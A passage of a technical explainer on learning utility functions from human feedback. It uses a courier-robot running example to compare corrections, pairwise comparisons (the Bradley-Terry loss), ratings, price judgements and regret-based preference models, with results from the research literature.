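Suppose the courier robot can choose between trip A, trip B and a dry detour of 20 steps. It starts with both weights at 0 and proposes trip A. The user corrects it to B, and the weights become 8 − 4 = 4 per step and 0 − 2 = −2 per wet tile. The step weight is now positive, so the robot proposes the detour. The user again corrects it to B, and the weights become −8 and −2. After five more corrections, assuming the robot proposes the detour when it ties with B, the weights reach −4 and −10 and the robot proposes B. The penalty for a wet tile is now 2.5 times the penalty for a step. The true ratio is 3, but 2.5 is close enough to choose correctly among these trips.

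Jain and colleagues measured regret, the average gap in the user's true utility between the best trajectory and the proposed one. If each correction closes, on average, at least a fraction α of the gap in its round, regret after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/(α√T). This bound halves when the number of rounds quadruples and doubles when α halves. The proof assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

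The team tested the update rule on 16 grocery checkout tasks, using 1,300 expert-rated trajectories. They scored how well each method ranked the trajectories, with 1 as perfect. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the rule averaged 0.89 for its top choice, compared with 0.57 for hand-coded preferences. A method that treated every correction as the best possible trajectory scored 0.45, because its training examples came to contradict each other. In a small study with a real robot, five users needed about five corrections and 5.5 minutes per task. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) added 35 household tasks and a second robot. Users could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list, push the arm into place, or drag a point of the path on a screen.

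### What each kind of preference asks of the user

A correction is also a comparison between two trajectories. Users can compare actions or states too. Wirth and colleagues describe how each type of comparison divides the work between the user and the algorithm.

Comparing two actions in the same state is hard for the user, who has to foresee the long-term result of each. The algorithm then mainly has to pick the preferred action and generalise to new states. If the user instead looks only at the immediate effect, the answers are hard to combine across states.

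Comparing two states is slightly easier for the user, who no longer has to consider individual actions but must still judge how things will go from each state. The algorithm needs to know which actions lead to the preferred state.

Comparing two finished trajectories is easiest for the user, who can see how both turned out. But the algorithm then has to work out which steps made the difference, which is known as the credit assignment problem. This is harder when the trajectories start in different states. If the courier robot starts near the door in one clip and at the far end of the yard in another, the user may prefer the first because of where the robot started, not what it did.

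### The Bradley-Terry loss

To learn from comparisons, most methods assume that users are more likely to choose correctly when the difference is large. The Bradley-Terry model gives each trajectory a positive strength, exp(U), and makes the chance of choosing it equal to its share of the pair's total strength:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(U(B)) / [exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(U(B)) leaves only the difference in utility, d = U(B) − U(A):

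P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the logistic function. The courier's utilities are −8 for B and −10 for A, so d is 2 and the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the user prefers B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's answer. It is 0.13 if the user prefers B and 2.13 if the user prefers A.

Minimising this loss is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of inputs. For trips B and A, the weighted sum is

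d = 4w₁ − 2w₂

because B has 4 more steps and 2 fewer wet tiles. The inputs are differences between features, and there is no constant term. A gradient step on one comparison changes the weights as follows:

new w = old w + α × (1 − P) × [φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)]

Here α is the step size and P is the probability that the model assigned to the user's answer. This is the rule for corrected trajectories with an extra factor that is larger when the user's answer was less probable. The more probable answer, B, moves the weights 0.12 of the full distance, and A moves them 0.88.

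The learned difference in utility, d, depends on how consistently the user picks B. The best-fitting d is about 2 if the user picks B 88 times out of 100, and about 4 if the user picks B 98 times. If the user always picks B, the loss keeps falling as d grows, as it does with the softmax, which is the same formula when there are only two actions. Adding 100 to both utilities leaves d unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. As before, this one comparison cannot determine both weights.

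The usual preference model assumes that people compare the total rewards of trajectories, while regret-based models assume that they compare how far the choices in each trajectory fell short of the best choices. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy with the Bradley-Terry loss, without fitting a separate utility function.

### Other losses for comparisons

Wirth and colleagues list the losses researchers had used by 2017. In the table, d is the utility of the preferred trajectory minus that of the rejected one. The last two columns show the loss for the courier when the user prefers B (d = 2) and A (d = −2).

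| Loss | Rule | User prefers B | User prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if d is 0 or less, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 0 | 3 |
| Linear | −d | −2 | 2 |
| Piecewise linear | −d if d is positive, otherwise −2d | −2 | 4 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | log(1 + exp(−d)) | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Gaussian | −log of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of d | 0.02 | 3.78 |
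| Combined, with 10 comparisons | −log of a probability that is 90% zero-one and 10% logistic | 0.01 | 4.43 |
| Averaged ramp | −log of a probability that rises in a straight line from 0 at d = −ε to 1 at d = ε, averaged over ε from 0 to 4 | 0.08 | 2.57 |

The zero-one loss counts mistakes but ignores their size, and it is hard to minimise. The linear losses keep falling as d grows, even when the order is already right, so one easy comparison with a very large d can outweigh several wrong ones. The hinge loss stops falling once d reaches the margin, and the logistic loss levels off as d grows.

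Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, designed the combined loss so that getting one more comparison right always matters more than widening the gaps in the others. They estimated the weights from 100,000 random samples, drawn after a warm-up of the same length, and suggested the piecewise linear loss as a substitute that requires less computation.

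Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) used a hinge loss in *APRIL* and asked an expert only whether each new attempt beat the best one so far. A couple of dozen answers were enough to learn a competent policy for two small problems, Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment.

### Ranking actions without a utility function

*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) argues that exact utilities are often unnecessary and arbitrary. Chess annotators mark moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, but they do not say how many more games the better move would win. In an earlier study of simulated cancer treatment, researchers had to pick a reward for a patient's death, and chose −60.

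Fürnkranz and colleagues instead rank the actions in each state. Their algorithm tries every action several times, following the current policy to the end each time, and compares the results. It uses these comparisons to train a classifier for each pair of actions, then ranks the actions by the classifiers' votes. At the courier's gate, B gets two votes, C gets one and A gets none. If builders close trip B, the robot can take C, whereas a policy learner that stored only the best action would have no second choice. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this version with comparisons computed from simulated outcomes, not human judgements.

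This approach also leaves room for trajectories that the user cannot compare, but it can fail to rank policies when outcomes are uncertain. Because they have no numbers to average, Fürnkranz and colleagues call one policy better than another only if it is at least as likely to reach every level of quality. Suppose again that there is an even chance that the puddles on trip A have dried, which would make it better than B. Trip A is then more likely to give an excellent result, but B is more likely to avoid a bad one, so neither counts as better, although a robot with accurate utilities would take A.

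### Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the Bradley-Terry loss to neural networks and to much harder tasks than the earlier test problems. Three processes ran at the same time: people compared pairs of video clips of a policy network's behaviour, a reward network learned from all the comparisons so far, and the policy network learned by reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward.

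Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and people took 3 to 5 seconds to answer. They could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say they could not compare the two. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and incomparable pairs were discarded. The reward network scored each step, and the sum of those scores was the clip's utility.

The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted preference for the courier's trip B from 0.88 to 0.84. This assumption matters more when the difference d is large. If d is 20 and the user picks the worse option by mistake, the loss without the assumption is 20, and that one mistake could distort the whole fit. With the assumption, the loss is about 3.

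Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks on random samples of the comparisons and averaged their normalised scores. They chose the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most for new comparisons, although this made the results worse in some tasks.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers were between half as useful and fully as useful as answers computed from the true reward, except on one task in which a four-legged robot had to walk. Human answers were more useful there because the instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright.

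The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. With computed answers, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Beam Rider and Pong and eventually on Seaquest and Qbert, but never on Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on computed ones, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

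With this method, agents also learned behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The agents learned even though the two clips in a pair almost never started in the same state. This weakens the claim by Wirth and colleagues, published the same year, that no algorithm they knew of could handle comparisons between clips with different starting states. But each result with human feedback came from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks.

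Later methods made better use of each comparison, for example by storing the agent's past behaviour and rescoring it whenever the reward network changed. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark that used simulated users to compare the 2017 method with one of these later methods. Both methods did well when the users made no errors and much worse when they did.

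### When the Bradley-Terry assumption fails

Real preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when they don't, the fitted utility function gives the closest approximation the model allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data.

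Suppose users prefer trip A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. No utility function can represent this cycle. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the trips equal utility and predicts 0.5 for every pair. If A and B appear together ten times as often as the other pairs, the fit predicts about 0.67 for A over B, but only 0.41 for B over C and for C over A. It then gets two of the three majority preferences wrong, and which two depends on how often users are shown each pair.

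More data does not eliminate the error that arises when preferences don't fit the model. Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on simulated preferences that fitted the model and on others that did not. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.028 when the preferences fitted the model and 0.066 when they did not, even though the learned utilities had come close to the best available approximation in both cases.

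The team also showed that the model is exactly right if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources. An answer's utility is then the logarithm of the probability that the preferred source produces it divided by the probability that the rejected source does. An answer three times as likely to come from the preferred source has a utility of log 3, or about 1.1. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong if people produce the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. The same concern would apply to corrected robot trajectories, since the user starts from the robot's proposal.

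Even when the model is right, the learner needs clear differences in utility and comparisons that cover the cases it will face later. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the test labels 82.2% of the time, while models trained on two safety-focused datasets reached 74.0% and 74.8%. The utility differences in those two datasets were almost as large as in UltraFeedback, but their comparisons covered the test cases poorly. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

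## Do ratings or comparisons give the better utility function?

A utility function can be learned from either ratings or comparisons, but a rating can carry more information. If a user scores trip A at −10 and trip B at −8, the scores show that B is better by 2 and that both are worse than a trip scored 0. A comparison gives only the order of the two trips. The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, while a choice among five grades carries up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Comparisons also have no zero point, so a user who hates both trips can only say which is less bad, unless the designer adds a fixed option to some of the questions, such as leaving the parcel until tomorrow.

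But the extra information in a rating comes on the rater's own scale, and people's scales differ.

### Two raters with different scales

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same preferences about the courier's trips, but Ben takes 4 points off every score:

| Rater | Trip A | Trip B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −10 | −8 | 2 |
| Ben | −14 | −12 | 2 |

If Ana happens to rate only trip A and Ben only trip B, the regression has to fit

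4w₁ + 2w₂ = −10

8w₁ = −12

This gives −1.5 per step and −2 per wet tile. The robot then scores trip A at −10 and trip B at −12, so it takes A, the wet route, which both people like less. If Ana and Ben each compare the two trips instead, Ben's 4 points cancel when one trip's score is subtracted from the other's, and both people pick B. Ben would also still pick B if he compressed his scores into half the range.

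A designer can add an unknown offset for each rater to the regression, but the learner can estimate it only if each person rates several trips. When many raters are assigned trips at random, the offsets average out like ordinary noise. They do more harm when strict raters mostly see good trips, or when one person's standards drift during a session, as the trainers' did in the GUIDE study.

### When one person trains one agent

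White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, handle a user's strictness inside the loss. The user puts each short clip into one of a few classes, such as "bad" and "good". The learner adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and rescales the totals so that the worst rated clip gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then sets the boundaries between classes so that it places as many clips in each class as the user did. For a clip with rescaled total R, the predicted probability of a class is proportional to

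exp[−k × (R − lower boundary) × (R − upper boundary)]

where k is larger for a more consistent user. The learner adjusts the reward function to make the user's actual classes more probable.

Suppose the boundary between "bad" and "good" is 0.5 and k is 10. A clip with R = 0.7 then has a 0.88 probability of being called good. If a stricter user's ratings put the boundary at 0.8, the probability for the same clip is 0.27. Because the stricter boundary already makes a "bad" rating likely, that rating changes the reward function little.

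*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that this loss ignores the order of the classes, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. The objection seems too strong, because the formula penalises larger errors more. For example, with five equal classes and k = 30, the loss for a clip that the user put in the second-best class is about 1.5 if R lies in the middle of the best class, and about 5.3 if R lies in the middle of the second-worst.

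White and colleagues tested the method with 20 people who had never seen the tasks. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order, and trained a separate agent with each kind of feedback. Seven people taught a simulated cheetah to run and seven taught a simulated swimmer. In both tasks, the agents trained on ratings earned about as much true reward as those trained on comparisons, or more. The other six people taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and the researchers thought the best flip learned from ratings looked closer to what they wanted than the best one learned from comparisons.

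With only two classes, a rating carries at most one bit, like a comparison, so a finer scale cannot explain these results. Participants did give ratings faster than comparisons, at 14.03 a minute against 8.7, and a rating of "good" also indicates an absolute level of quality. They found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. However, the groups were small, and one cheetah trained on ratings finished with a negative reward while all the others had positive ones.

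Adding more rating classes did not always help. When one of the researchers rated the cheetah using two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. With computed ratings, a simulated walker did better with more classes, but a four-legged robot did worse.

Each participant trained a private agent, so the study could not show what happens when a learner mixes Ana's ratings with Ben's.

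### Both kinds of label on the same answers

Language model developers do mix raters. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of answers. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and dropped pairs on which people disagreed widely or showed no clear preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

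The ratings and preferences mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a preference that the five-point scale was too coarse to record.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's score is the percentage of prompts on which it gives the better answer a higher reward, averaged over four categories.

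| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Multiplying each pair's loss by its preference strength, from 1 to 3, makes a "much better" pair count three times as much as a "slightly better" one. This weighting closed most of the gap between comparisons and ratings. Adding comparisons after the regression helped only when the loss used their strength. Wang and colleagues conclude that the labels' format matters little as long as training uses all the information in them.

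The study's design favored ratings. Annotators saw both answers together, so their ratings may have been partly comparative, and averaging over several people reduced the effect of differences in how they used the scale. But RewardBench favored comparisons, because it checks only the order of two answers to the same prompt.

The absolute level of a score matters in other uses, such as filtering training data. The regression model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on RewardBench, and these could only be interpreted by comparing them with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning.

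### Simulated feedback on ten tasks

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated robot and driving tasks. They computed all the feedback from the true reward. For ratings, they divided the range of returns into ten equal intervals and graded each segment from 1 to 10 accordingly. For comparisons, they preferred the segment with the higher return and left out pairs with nearly equal returns. The other kinds included demonstrations, corrections and descriptions. A description gave the average reward for a group of similar states and actions.

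No kind of feedback was best on every task, but descriptions usually did well. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward functions learned from either ratings or comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions.

These results are evidence against the common view that comparisons are better feedback than ratings, but they don't test the main reason people hold it, which is that some raters score more harshly than others. Metz and colleagues computed every rating for a task with one formula, so the ratings had no such differences. They also found that how closely a learned reward function tracked the true one was a poor predictor of how well the resulting agent performed.

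### Can comparisons be insufficient in principle?

Even perfect comparisons may not tell the agent how much better one option is than another, which it needs to know when it is uncertain about the outcome. Suppose the courier sets off before dawn and cannot tell whether the yard has flooded. The yard is dry on two mornings out of three, and the short trip then has a utility of −4, against −8 for the long one. On the third morning the yard is flooded and the short trip ruins the parcel, for a utility of −30. The short trip averages about −12.7, so the courier should take the long one. If the short trip's utility on flooded mornings were −10 instead, it would average −6 and be the right choice. The user would prefer the short trip on dry mornings and the long one on flooded mornings in both cases, so no algorithm given only those comparisons can choose correctly in both.

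Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a general version for language models. They treat a model as a fixed set of m strategies learned in its initial training. Further training changes only which strategy the model uses for which prompts, and the model cannot tell all prompts apart. The theorem allows unlimited comparisons from a perfect labeller, who says which of any two strategies gives the better answer to each prompt. Even so, for any model and any training algorithm, there is some utility function for which the trained model falls short of the best possible model by a factor at least proportional to √m.

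The strategies most at risk are those that seldom win but avoid disasters, like the long trip. Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, in which a language model goes back over its own reasoning, is one of them. For each of 50 questions, they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This fits their argument, but the judge was not a person, and the test left out cases where backtracking would have corrected a wrong answer.

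The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **The agent cannot tell some situations apart.** If the courier could see the flood, it could follow the user's preference each morning and would not need the sizes.
- **The utility function is the worst case.** The theorem does not estimate how much a typical user would lose.
- **People compare only answers to the same prompt.** Comparisons across prompts might supply some of the missing information. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that they trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, in tests that used another reward model as the standard.
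- **The labeller never errs.** Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often people err shows how strong their preference is.

The last assumption is the most disputed. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many repeated comparisons by one Bradley-Terry user would reveal that user's utilities up to a constant, which would remove the problem. Whether this works for a group is less clear. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the fitted utility difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, because it depends on how many people are on each side, not on how strongly they feel.

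Zhao and colleagues reply that errors may not depend on the strength of a preference at all, and that if they do, the learner would need to know exactly how. They also prove that the problem remains if the strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula are the utilities themselves instead of their exponentials. A user then picks an answer worth 2 over one worth 1 two-thirds of the time, and on another prompt picks an answer worth 20 over one worth 10 just as often. The learner can infer the ratio of utilities within each prompt from these choices, but not how much each prompt matters.

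Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a more practical example. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The two preferences are almost equally common, but more is at stake in the medical one. They add that datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair. This matters less for a utility function built on shared features, because it can pool evidence from many similar pairs.

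### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum asked people what they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. They divided each person's prices by that person's standard deviation, so that big spenders would not dominate. The learner then fits the difference in utility to the price:

loss = [U(better answer) − U(worse answer) − price]²

Like a comparison, this cancels a rater's offset, but it keeps the strength of the preference.

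In one experiment, people judged individual answers from two models that differed on only three prompts, and also said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum used the judgements of individual answers to choose between the models. Training on prices selected the model people preferred in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on plain comparisons. Both methods fitted the policy directly, so the result is more about what the labels contain than about how to build a reward model.

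A full-sized chatbot favoured the preferred answer on new prompts about equally often when trained with prices (51.6%) and without them (51.1%). When prompts were weighted by price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Prices helped the model get the more important cases right, but made its style somewhat worse. The prices were hypothetical, however, and may differ from what people would actually pay.

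### Learning from both kinds of feedback

A developer who has both ratings and comparisons can train one network on them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, gave a language model two output layers. One learns from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other is trained by regression to predict ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, so both kinds of feedback update the layers they share.

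With a 2-billion-parameter model, 40,000 comparisons and a smaller set of human ratings, the joint model's comparison layer scored 71.0 on RewardBench, against 64.2 for a model trained on the comparisons alone. The rating layer gained more, scoring 79.9 with a 7-billion-parameter model and the same data, against 66.0 for a model trained on the ratings alone. But the joint model was trained on both datasets and each of the others on only one, so part of the gain may come from having more data. Averaging two separately trained models was less reliable. In one test it did worse than the comparison model alone, which Zhang and colleagues blame on the weak rating model.

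*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines ratings and comparisons in a single output. The reward model gives each answer a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. The predicted chance that people prefer one answer is the chance that a grade drawn for it is higher than a grade drawn for the other. Suppose the first answer has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the second has a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of a 3. An 8 is higher than both of the second answer's possible grades, and a 5 is higher only than the 3, so the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The final score is the average grade, 6.8 for the first answer and 4.5 for the second.

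The model learns these probabilities from comparisons. Replacing its loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The original model's grades also had some absolute meaning, with good answers generally above 5 and bad ones below. Comparisons alone cannot set that threshold, so it probably came from what the language model had already learned about grading.

Adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" fixed the level more firmly by pushing the probability towards grades 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively. On RewardBench, the labels cut the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.62% to 5.18%. The labels had a mixed effect on how often the model picked the better answer. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, but fell from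 91.3% to 88.9% on the standard RewardBench test. The researchers suspect that the losses came from errors in the labels, most of which an AI system had produced with only simple corrections by people. In a role-playing task with more careful labels, accuracy rose throughout.

### What to ask people for

When one person trains one agent, ratings in a few classes are a sensible default because they are quick to give and there are no differences between raters' scales to worry about. Comparisons are safer when many people each judge a few items, and they can also capture differences too small to show on a rating scale.

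An agent that has to trade a small gain in one situation against a large loss in another needs to know how strongly the user prefers one option to another, and an agent that must reject bad options needs to know how good each option is in absolute terms. Collecting this information need not take much extra effort. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators reported that naming a price took only 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which a number of ratings proportional to (log m)² keeps the shortfall within a constant factor for any number of strategies. Those ratings could be as simple as flagging the worst answers, so a designer who already collects comparisons can add a few ratings to them.

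## What do people's judgements measure?

More ratings, or finer-grained ones, won't help a learner that misinterprets what the user was judging. Suppose the courier robot sets off on trip C, which has 6 steps and 1 wet tile, and the user presses +1. The learner gets the same training example whether the user means that the tile under the robot is dry, that trip C is a good way to reach the door, or that trip C is better than trip A, which the robot took yesterday.

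### Reward, return and value

Wirth and colleagues sort learned utility functions by how much of the future a score includes.

A reward-based function scores one step on its own, such as −1 for the first step of trip A. The agent then has to add up the steps' scores and plan. The user can judge finished trips, but only by qualities captured in the robot's state and action at each step, so these judgements can't reflect a dislike of seeing the same route two days in a row.

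A return-based function gives trip A a single score, −10, without dividing it among the steps. This requires the least from the user, but the designer usually has to supply a short list of features that describe a whole trip.

A value-based function scores a state by everything that would follow if the agent acted optimally from there. The gate scores −8 because trip B is the best route from that point. The agent only has to move to the highest-scoring state within reach because the user does the planning, as in TAMER. The score also holds for only one best policy. If builders close trip B, the gate's score drops to −9, even though none of the remaining steps has become worse.

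All three kinds of function assume that the user's judgement of a given action does not depend on how well the agent was doing before.

### The virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green cells. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green cells, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

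After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with scolding and a mild electric shock on one side, praise and treats on the other, and "do nothing" at 0. Every dog followed a script, behaving as described for two rounds and taking the alright route in the third. All participants therefore rated the same first step in the third round, and only the dog's history differed.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
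|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly and punish it otherwise. Ratings varied widely within each group and did not differ significantly between the alright and good groups.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage as a model of such feedback. Trip C, with a return of −9, has an advantage of +1 if the courier always takes trip A, 0 if it always takes C, and −1 if it always takes B. The advantage explains why the ratings changed sign, but does not fit them exactly. The advantage of the step would be about 0 for an alright dog, yet those dogs got the lowest mean rating. Perhaps participants were punishing the dog for failing to improve.

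If feedback measures advantage, that would also explain why trainers give less of it as training goes on. Once the courier always takes trip B, that trip has an advantage of 0, so trainers have nothing left to praise. Fatigue could also reduce feedback, but it would not make one group praise a step that another group punished.

### When old ratings mislead

A regression assumes that the same action always gets the same rating, apart from noise. Suppose the robot courier usually takes trip A at first. The user gives trip C +1 on five occasions and trip B +2 on two. The robot switches to trip B, and on the next eight trips the user, now used to it, gives 0. The average rating is 1 for C and 0.4 for B, so a robot that picks the trip with the highest predicted rating goes back to C, even though B is the better trip. TAMER would avoid this particular error because it ignores ratings of 0, but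 a model fitted to continuous ratings, such as GUIDE's, would count them.

One remedy is to give recent ratings more weight. This makes sense if the user's wishes have changed, for example if they no longer mind wet parcels. But it makes the courier's problem worse. B's recent ratings are all 0, so its weighted average falls towards 0, while C keeps its average of 1 because nobody has rated it since.

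The comparisons that Ji and Chen built from the GUIDE ratings suit this case better. They paired only ratings given within 5 seconds of each other, and treated a pair as a tie if the ratings differed by less than 5% of the scale. If the courier's learner did this over a suitably longer window, the early ratings would show that B beats C, and the later zeros would only tie with each other. Ji and Chen's reward models worked better than regression when the trainer's feedback was good, and combining many trainers' models by vote helped when it was poor.

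Another approach is to use a learner that tolerates different kinds of feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers trainers who report the reward for one step, who report the advantage, or who give 1 for the action they had in mind and 0 for any other. It proves that a variant of COACH, a method that adjusts the policy directly, converges with any of these trainers as long as the trainer is consistent. It also cites behavioural evidence that people rarely report one-step rewards.

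### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

Comparisons raise the same question, because a designer has to assume what makes one clip better than another. Christiano and colleagues put the summed rewards of two clips, σ₁ and σ₂, into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(sum of rewards in σ₁ − sum of rewards in σ₂)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial return model. They propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Let V\* and Q\* be the values under the best possible policy. The regret of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the return that the agent gives up by choosing action a. It is the advantage under the best policy with the sign reversed. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and

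P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

If every action has a certain result, the values of the states in the middle cancel:

regret(σ) = V\*(first state) − [sum of rewards in σ + V\*(last state)]

Suppose the courier is two steps into trip B, with 6 dry steps to go. In one clip it moves two steps towards the door, and in the other it moves two steps back to the gate. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial return model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. The regret of the forward clip is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and that of the backward clip is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the forward clip a probability of 0.98 of being preferred.

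The two models agree on complete trips from the same starting point unless outcomes depend on chance, in which case they can disagree. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision under the regret model even if the ticket wins, because Q\* averages over all possible outcomes.

### What perfect comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that if people followed it exactly and compared every possible pair of clips of a given length infinitely often, the learner could find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. A clip has zero regret if it contains only best actions, and positive regret otherwise. The learner can therefore use the comparisons to find the clips with zero regret, and from those the best actions in each state. The result holds whether or not people make random errors.

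The partial return model does not always have this property. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but each of the courier's dry steps would then earn +1, and the robot would earn the most by never arriving. We also can't infer the discount factor from comparisons of single steps. And if people never make errors, we may not be able to tell from their comparisons which gambles are worth taking.

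The courier that sets off before dawn faces such a gamble, because comparisons of outcomes cannot show whether the short trip has a utility of −30 or −10 when there is a flood. A user who compares decisions would always prefer the long trip in the first case and the short trip in the second. The learner could then choose correctly, but only because the user has already averaged over the possible outcomes and ignored what happened each morning.

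### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid to see which model fits real answers. Players earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually lost 1 or 2 for each move. After removing data from people who seemed inattentive or had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

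The regret model predicted held-out answers better than the partial return model did, but neither predicted individual answers well. The average logistic loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answer that people gave.

The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model when the learner had few comparisons. With larger sets, both models always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial return model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

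The researchers taught participants the rewards, so the study shows how people turn known rewards into preferences. People acting on their own wishes may judge differently. The regret model is also harder to fit, because V\* and Q\* change whenever the learner adjusts the reward function. Knox and colleagues approximated them with a set of policies prepared in advance.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

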